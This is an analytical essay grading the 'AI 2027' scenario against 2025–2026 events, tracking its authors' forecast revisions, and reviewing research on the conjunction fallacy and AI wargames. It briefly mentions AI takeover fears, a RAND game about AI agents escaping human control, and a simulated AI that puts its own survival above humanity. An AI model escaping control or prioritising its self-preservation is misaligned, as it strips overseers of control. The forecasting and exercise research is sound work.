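By the time American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in autumn 2026, "AI 2027" had been public for about a year and a half, so its early chapters could be compared with events. It has been fairly accurate about technical and commercial trends and less accurate about governments. Its authors moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026. Over the same period, most experts and professional forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

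### Breaking a story into claims

Graders break a scenario into dated claims because they can't score it as a whole. The late 2026 chapter of *AI 2027* puts the leading company's revenue for the year at $35 billion and AI's share of American power capacity at 2.5%. It also describes the stock market rising 30% that year and 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington. All four claims can be checked, but the power figure extends a trend in computing, whereas the protest is a guess about how people will react. Averaging the results for both kinds of claim would hide this difference.

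Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, that the team tried to give its best guess on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, but had to fill in other details that it knew were unlikely. For example, he put the chance that AI systems would acquire the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Counting every wrong detail as a failed forecast is therefore too harsh.

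For quantitative predictions, the authors compare the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published, and the scenario predicted that the leading companies would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took about six months instead of the predicted less than three, so on this measure events moved at a little less than half the scenario's pace.

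In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. These later dates only make sense if events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. Kokotajlo's method includes a step for checking this, but the check is a matter of judgement, and he and his co-authors have an obvious interest in the answer.

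### "AI 2027" against events

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and found most of the other claims on schedule. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew as expected, so the project averaged by category to keep computing power from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

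Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. The estimate may have risen partly because the update dropped the test scores for mid-2025, which included one of the worst misses.

| Subject | In "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a software test, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
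| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leader's margin over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leader's margin over China, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
| Security of the leading company, mid-2026 | Can withstand top criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Below that standard |
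| Chinese government, mid-2026 | Begins merging the country's AI research | No sign of it by August |

AI 2027 predicted capability gains somewhat too early. It expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on real software problems, to rise 13 points in a few months, but the score rose 2.5. Revenue has grown faster than predicted. AI 2027 expected the leading company to reach $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had passed that by September. Revenue is useful evidence of capability because a model that only looks capable is less likely to win customers than to score well on a benchmark. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research.

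#### AI's contribution to AI research

In "AI 2027", AI speeds up research on algorithms by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. This speedup is the most important quantity in the scenario and the hardest to measure. In 2025, the research group METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Staff may overestimate the help they get, and research speeds up by much less than coding does, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

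The forecast of how much AI would help researchers was among the worst results in the February grading. AI Futures Project staff had assumed too high a starting point, and they explained to readers that METR's trial had not yet come out when they wrote the scenario. By their revised estimate, AI was helping researchers at the end of 2025 about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. Its contribution was growing roughly as they expected, but from a lower level.

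In November 2026, METR's next estimate put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this means that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times faster, which is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. The scenario had looked most exaggerated on this measure, but within nine months the measure became the main reason to think it had been too cautious. However, METR's estimate covers only one company, and its range is wide.

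#### Security and governments

In the scenario, AI becomes good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline work, thinks Anthropic's Mythos model fits this closely. Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system.

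Mythos, announced in April 2026, came either later or earlier than the story predicted, depending on which passage it is compared with. The story first describes a model as a good hacker in late 2025, which would make Mythos a few months late. If Mythos instead corresponds to the more dangerous Agent-2 of January 2027, it came about nine months early. The companies' own defenses are clearly behind the story's schedule. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expresses doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI deserves the security rating the story gives its leading company, because neither is secure against current AI agents.

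The scenario's political forecasts were its least accurate. The authors admit that they aren't China experts, and that they would probably have heard by August if Beijing had combined its AI companies and made computing power a priority. They call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it. The American and Chinese governments began arranging official talks in May 2026, more than a year before diplomats start outlining a treaty in the scenario. An official could reasonably have used the technical chapters to plan for 2026, but one who relied on the China storyline would have got the timing wrong.

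### Gradings by outsiders

A consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has tracked 53 predictions from the scenario. In spring 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Its headline figure is that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were on schedule or better. The share rises to 61% if the nine predictions that are not yet testable are excluded, and to 87% if the emerging ones are excluded as well.

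The consultant's main finding is that risks have arrived before the capabilities expected to produce them. The consultant also writes that most capability predictions are running behind, which is hard to reconcile with a table in which only four of 53 predictions are behind. The grading isn't fully independent, because it uses the authors' own grades as a reference point.

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do*, a review of his predictions, called this the clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion, but readers objected that the deadline had not yet passed. His forecast was too high for any single AI company, while the revenue forecast in "AI 2027" was much too low, although both reports argue that AI will develop very quickly.

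Kokotajlo also published an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. It anticipated step-by-step reasoning by AI models, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that one could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he feared, so his forecasts about society were again weaker than those about technology.

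### How Kokotajlo's dates moved

In 2018, Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median AGI date of about 2070. By 2022, he had moved it to 2027. The AI Futures Project has published this history, along with the reasons it could find. The later entries below come from its updates.

| When he made the forecast | Median date | Milestone | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft of the scenario) | 2027 | AGI | Unchanged since late 2022 |
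| February 2025, and at publication in April | 2028 | AGI | Research on the gap between doing well on tests and doing real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | Discussion with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | AGI | Events were slower than the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI | Little change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | AGI | Faster progress in coding |
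| August 2026 | End of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher | Little change, but new methods agreed |
| November 2026 | During 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superhuman AI researcher only has to replace a company's research staff, so it would probably come first. In January 2026, journalists also mistakenly compared different kinds of estimate, the team's old most likely year (2027) and its new medians, which made a revision of two to three years look a year longer.

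*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision in enough detail to follow. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling every five and a half months. He changed this to four months after seeing results for several new models. He had also assumed that AI would have to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If the doubling time stays constant, the second change alone brings the forecast forward by about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. That change rested on his judgement of one model, so someone else with the same data could have kept the requirement at three years.

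Since August, the team has also made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but the team had given this little thought, and some members had assumed they did not. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, the forecasts no longer apply, so a late arrival would not count against them.

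### The dispute over the timeline model

"AI 2027" came with a statistical model to support its dates. In mid-2025, a blogger who writes as titotal criticized the model at length, mainly for the shape of one curve. The model gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes about 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD's fastest scenario. Such a curve reaches infinity within a few years, whether AI can now manage tasks that take an hour or a second. The assumption therefore almost guarantees an early date, and titotal thought there was too little theory or data to justify it.

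The forecasters apologized for a graph shared on social media that did not show a typical run of the model. They also dropped one of their arguments for an accelerating curve and conceded that one component, based on a test of AI research tasks, might not belong in the model. They kept the accelerating curve itself. An AI that could do every coding task would have no longest task, so the length of the tasks AI can do must at some point grow faster than a steady doubling. This is a fair argument that growth will accelerate, but it does not establish when.

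The faulty graph also affected the scoring, making AI progress look well behind schedule when it was on schedule according to the model itself. By February 2026, task lengths had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph.

The team replaced this model in December 2025, and in August 2026 it added a method that relies less on the disputed curve and starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median inputs were that AI doubled programmers' speed as of that August, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up corresponds to fully automated coding. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method puts fully automated coding in May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought the true speed-up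 in August could be as low as 1.04 times normal speed, which would move the date to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on programming speed, revenue and task length, gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

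AI then progressed faster than the improved model had predicted, the opposite of the error titotal had warned about. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the team's fastest forecasts, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland had set his own dates later than the model's to allow for unknown errors. In August he still thought this had been the right choice, but by November he expected AI to overtake human AI researchers during 2027.

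### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and had been accused of believing company hype, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

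Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which tracks the views of experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a competitive programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel expected AI to complete three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

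The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

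Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. An increase from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%, so AI can keep scoring near zero on a test until shortly before mastering it. Superforecasters may also have erred by expecting things to stay much as they are, which is usually a good rule in geopolitics.

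Most forecasters did correctly expect AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now. Respondents to an earlier survey, which covered only 2025, also made errors in both directions. They predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual figure was 81%, but they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concluded that overshooting on benchmarks gave forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, though someone can expect AI to do very well on tests and still think that tests reveal little about real work.

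Surveys on AGI itself are harder to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, reports that the median date for AGI in one large survey of researchers moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds taken a year apart. Respondents put the full automation of labor in 2116. That question also involves economic adoption, but a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Differences in wording can shift the answers to a single question by 10 to 15 years. The review also notes that too few long-range AGI forecasts have come due for anyone to know which forecasters are well calibrated.

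### The revisions of November 2026

METR's estimate changed more minds than any other result that year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the responses. Dwarkesh Patel, an influential podcaster who had expected slower progress, now thought superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI on human feedback, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause. The news also reached readers in the armed forces. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), in the national security publication Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

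Lifland and his colleagues tried several ways of turning METR's figure into a date. They got late 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated, and mid-2028 by extending its staff's estimates of their productivity. When they discarded every run of their model that disagreed with METR, the remaining runs had a median of February 2027. They settled on 2027 and estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

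These revisions should count for less than their number suggests, because they are mostly responses to one estimate about one company. If METR is wrong, all of them will need revising. Other people read the same estimate and remained skeptical. Karthik Tadepalli, who had written a largely favorable explanation of METR's report, objected in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the estimate covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that this automation is coming. They think the next stage will be slow because AI has to gather data in other fields, where it can't simply run more experiments on a computer. METR's report has no evidence about that stage. Tadepalli also suspected that extra computing power for experiments explained part of Anthropic's acceleration.

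Skeptics have also made predictions with specific dates. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of the scenario predicted that at the end of 2027 nothing especially scary would have happened, AI would not be meaningfully improving itself, and people would still be using the word "superintelligence" to describe something in the future. The prediction about self-improvement already looks doubtful if METR is roughly right, and the other two are still open.

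### Using the record in government

No simple correction would have worked for an official who relied on these forecasts. Adding a few years to Kokotajlo's dates seemed sensible in January 2026 but no longer did by November. Using superforecasters' views instead would have been worse for anyone planning around mathematics, coding or company revenue. For statements by company leaders, Todd suggests a rough rule that whatever they promise in six months will take six to 18. This fits the past year and a half but may not hold in the future.

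The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. At publication, Alexander described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace is therefore consistent with their expectations. Readers who took the story as a schedule would have expected faster progress, an easy mistake to make because detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are.

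AI 2027's accurate forecasts for 2025 and 2026 give little reason to trust its chapters on 2027 and after. The early chapters largely extend existing trends, and a skeptic who expected no sudden acceleration could have done the same and been just as accurate. Kokotajlo has said that the scenario seemed more speculative to him than his 2021 forecast had, because it tries to predict what happens once AI transforms AI research. The early results are better evidence for its forecasts of test scores and revenue than for its forecasts of whether AI systems will deceive their developers, how a president would respond, or whether China would negotiate. Its record on the president and China has been poor so far.

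When Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to about 2030, he revised how fast he expected progress to be, which doesn't settle whether automated AI research would speed up further research. Marcus responded that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was", but a median of 2030 still leaves a substantial chance of an earlier arrival. It would be evidence against this feedback if, for example, AI took over most of the coding at the leading companies but limits from experiments and data kept their overall progress at its old rate. METR's 2025 trial with programmers was weak evidence against the feedback, and its 2026 estimate for Anthropic is stronger evidence for it.

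## How scenarios affect judgement: experiments and exercises

Some readers mistook "AI 2027" for a timetable. This kind of mistake predates AI scenarios. Psychologists found in the early 1980s that adding a plausible cause to a prediction can make it seem more likely, even to professional forecasters.

### The conjunction fallacy

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from companies, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

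The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because any year with both events includes a suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few large answers) was 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 and called this error the conjunction fallacy. The gap was smaller in a question about oil, where forecasters gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices.

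Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Officials usually encounter scenarios in the same way. Someone who reads "AI 2027", for example, isn't also shown its ending without the story that leads up to it, and so can't compare the two.

The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth. An invasion of Poland was a believable cause of a rupture in 1982, and forecasters who had not thought of it may have put the chance of a suspension too low.

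Some psychologists think the fallacy is largely a matter of language, since people may take "probable" to mean "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by offering bets that did not mention probability. Players chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can never appear without the shorter one. Among those who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, so misunderstood words can't explain the whole effect.

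People sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, but they make this mistake less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100 were in each group. Among students who also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. A government department could use this method by asking its staff in how many of 100 possible futures AI automates AI research by 2028, and then in how many of those a foreign state steals the leading model.

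In the essay *Burdensome Details*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against relying on such fixes, because people who correct themselves when they see the two statements side by side may still make the error everywhere else. He worried in particular about detailed histories of the future, in which readers accept many unsupported claims because a few central ones are strong.

### The probability of a six-step scenario

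Suppose a scenario requires six independent events, each 80% likely. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, but a reader who finds every step convincing may feel about 80% sure of the whole scenario.

The steps in an AI scenario are rarely independent, because several of them depend on how fast the technology improves. Suppose there is a 75% chance that progress is fast, which makes each step 95% likely, and a 25% chance that it is slow, which makes each step 35% likely. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all six happening is 0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶, or about 55%. That is more than twice the 26% for independent steps. If the six steps always happened or failed together, the chance of all six would be 80%.

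Correlation can also be negative. For example, the theft of a model might frighten two governments into an early treaty, making a later arms race less likely. A scenario that includes both the theft and the arms race would then have a lower probability than the product of their separate probabilities.

Critics who dismiss a scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps should therefore use each step's probability given the steps before it. In a story like "AI 2027", where each period follows from the one before, these probabilities already account for the correlation between steps. Multiplying them is correct, and for a long story the product will still be small.

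A defender of scenarios can accept all of this and reply that a scenario represents a family of similar futures, and that planners should care about their combined probability rather than the exact story. If three of the six independent steps are incidental, such as which country steals the model or how a committee's vote divides, the chance that the other three all happen is about 51%. AI systems may well not acquire the particular goals they have in "AI 2027", but many other goals would produce much the same crisis.

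I think this reply is right about planning, but it works only if someone says which futures belong to the family.

Unless a family of scenarios is defined in advance, its author can widen it after the event to include whatever happened. Scenarios in the same family may also call for different policies. For example, better security at AI companies helps in scenarios where a state steals a model but does little in those where a company publishes one.

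Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that a story tends to make a plan's success look more probable than it is, a bias that matters for scenarios that recommend a policy. A plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which is easy to narrate, but it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. "AI 2040: Plan A" describes one course of events in which its deal works. To judge the chance of failure properly, a reader would have to imagine dozens of ways the deal could break down.

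### Experts who imagine more futures

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem among experts, who gave scenarios too much probability as they divided them into more specific stories. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), they considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and then imagined in more detail how each could come about. The probabilities they assigned then added up to more than 100%.

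For example, an expert might first give a country a 30% chance of breaking up. She then considers five routes to a break-up, finds each believable and gives each 10%. Her total is now 50%, although she has learned nothing new about the country. Tetlock found this increase was largest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, were good at seeing how almost any story might come true, and were otherwise his better forecasters.

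Official scenario sets carry the same risk. A reader who worked through all five of GO-Science's 2023 scenarios would have imagined a different kind of trouble in each.

But scenarios can also make people less sure of themselves. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business planning, reported in 1993 that people who had worked through several scenarios could give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Tetlock himself found that experts who imagined other ways the past could have gone were less prone to hindsight bias, the feeling that they had known the outcome all along.

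These results are compatible. People rate a scenario as more likely after reading it alone, while reading several conflicting scenarios makes a narrow forecast harder to defend. To get the second effect without probabilities that add up to more than 100%, officials could divide 100 points among futures that don't overlap, reserving some points for "none of these".

Whether inflating a reader's probability estimate does harm also depends on the estimate they started with. Todd's comparison of forecasts showed that most people expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. An official who had given automated AI research a 2% chance by 2028 might have moved closer to a reasonable estimate after reading "AI 2027", even if the story worked partly by exploiting a bias. The story could mislead a colleague who already thought such automation was likely.

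### How well officials judge probabilities

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries, and published the results in 2025. When the officials were 90% sure of a statement about international affairs, it was true a little less than 60% of the time. If they had been well calibrated, it would have been true about 90% of the time. About two minutes of training noticeably improved their answers.

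Written intelligence forecasts have a better record. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. The difference may be that Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly, whereas intelligence analysts write for demanding readers and have supervisors who check their drafts.

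Neither study was about AI, where officials have less experience to draw on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveys national security professionals about the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, including when they expect it, but it doesn't test whether their beliefs are well calibrated. Officials who are overconfident that AGI is hype won't prepare for it, and those who are overconfident about when it will arrive may plan only for that date.

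### The "Intelligence Rising" games

Players in a tabletop exercise have to act inside a scenario, so the exercise might affect their judgement more than reading about it would. It can also show them how their own decisions would change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability does not show this.

"Intelligence Rising" is the best documented of the AI games. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams represented governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two represented technology companies.

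Each turn covers two years. A team chooses its policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research capacity. It can keep some of these choices secret. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then works out the results using dice and each team's scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Research moves the teams up a "technology tree" toward what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it usually rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and earlier safety research makes a safe result more likely.

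Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that the project validated growing alarm about runaway competition. The games are weaker evidence for that alarm than the article suggests, because their rules and the choice of players make several of the usual outcomes more likely.

| Recurring outcome | What encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
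| AI advances very quickly | The designers set a pace faster than their own median forecasts |
| Teams steal each other's research | Teams have cyber power and can act in secret |
| Someone cheats on an agreement to slow down | The facilitator asks each party privately whether it will comply |
| China behaves more predictably than the United States | Mostly Western players portray China, and only the American team faces elections |
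| No team delays a finished system because of safety worries | Teams can win by finishing, though the facilitator nearly always offers the choice to wait |

The last outcome is the most interesting, because the players had a choice and many of them knew about the dangers. Teams sometimes did agree to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better. This gives some support for agreeing on limits before a company has a finished system. But players risk nothing real in a game, and a president would be under very different pressures.

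The facilitator's judgement matters as much as the rules. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which made a disputed claim about Chinese strategy a fact within the game.

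Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had exaggerated the pace for effect, and were surprised when it proved closer to reality than their own expectations.

### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. The game starts in April 2027 of the "AI 2027" story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this moment because it is the last one in the story that feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction.

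In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise with a dozen people. Other participants played the US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented everybody working on AI safety. Dice rolls determined the AI's values. It was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated into a third world war. The AI Futures Project used earlier games to write "AI 2027" and now starts its games from that story, so a new game that resembles the scenario does not independently confirm it.

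Changing a game's premise can reverse its result. One player took part in a version where a capable American president feared AI and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another version, China was the capable and worried country, and the AIs won easily. Two games prove little about the world, but they suggest that the result depends heavily on who the designer assumes is competent.

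### Exercises with serving officials

Congressional staffers have played the AI Futures Project's game. The groups that booked "Intelligence Rising" were mainly companies, think tanks, courses and student societies. The Paris game included former officials. Serving officials take part more often in exercises run by governments and larger research organizations.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded and publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring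 FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. They had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on its developer. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

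RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila based these sessions on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The sessions clearly link a published assessment of AI to discussions among senior officials, and no one has documented as clear a link for "Situational Awareness". They did not reach the third level of engagement, because the officials were making decisions for an imaginary cabinet.

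RAND has also run "hundreds" of simulations in its *"Day After" AGI Games* series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten games with 119 participants, including senior American officials. The games dealt with an epidemic, as did Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, but this one began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against natural diseases. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), players formed a mock committee of the National Security Council and had to respond to AI agents that had escaped human control.

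The players' assumptions strongly affected their advice. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that recommendations depended on how much time players thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. A scenario designer who writes that advantage into the premise will probably get more aggressive advice.

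Some government exercises have a different purpose. In April 2026, 14 executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and CrowdStrike joined military leaders at the Pentagon for a half-day game, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The game aimed to speed up the Army's adoption of AI agents for cyber defense, which some of those companies sell. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in March 2025 that contributed to *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota.

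### Measuring the effect on players

The three European sessions involved few officials, at most 60. "Intelligence Rising" drew heavily on people who already cared about AI risk, and in at least 25 of its 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that games can greatly change what players believe, making them more willing to accept that AI might transform society and more aware of how uncertain the future is. Facilitators formed these impressions during and just after the games, without a comparison group. The team is running a separate study with surveys and interviews.

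Even a well-measured change of belief would be hard to interpret. A player who leaves thinking an AI crisis is more likely may have learned something about how companies and governments interact, but may also be making the same error as the forecasters in Istanbul after spending four hours on one vivid scenario.

An experiment could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read a detailed scenario, a one-page forecast containing the same evidence, or several contrasting scenarios. They would then ask everyone to estimate the probability of a few events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, and to make a decision, such as how to divide a fixed budget. If officials who read the detailed scenario gave higher probabilities than those who read the forecast, the difference would be the effect of the storytelling, since both groups had the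 same evidence. Once the outcomes were known, researchers could check which group had judged better. They could also interview the officials again after six months to find out whether any had done anything differently at work.

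## Earlier cases in which governments acted on imagined futures

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, but older cases offer a rough substitute. Between 1957 and 2002, American leaders made major decisions after encountering three imagined futures: a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles, a teenager hacking into military computers, and a terrorist attack with smallpox. Enough documents are now public to examine how much the imagined future influenced each decision.

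### "WarGames" and computer security

In the film "WarGames" (1983), a high-school student uses his computer to break into the network of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. President Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. MEL Magazine recounts that four days later he described the plot at length to a room of cabinet members and congressmen, none of whom had seen the film. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

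Kaplan (2016), a journalist who has written a history of cyber war, says the question set off memos and studies that led 15 months later to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive put the Secretary of Defense in charge of protecting the government's telecommunications and computer systems, and gave the daily work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes.

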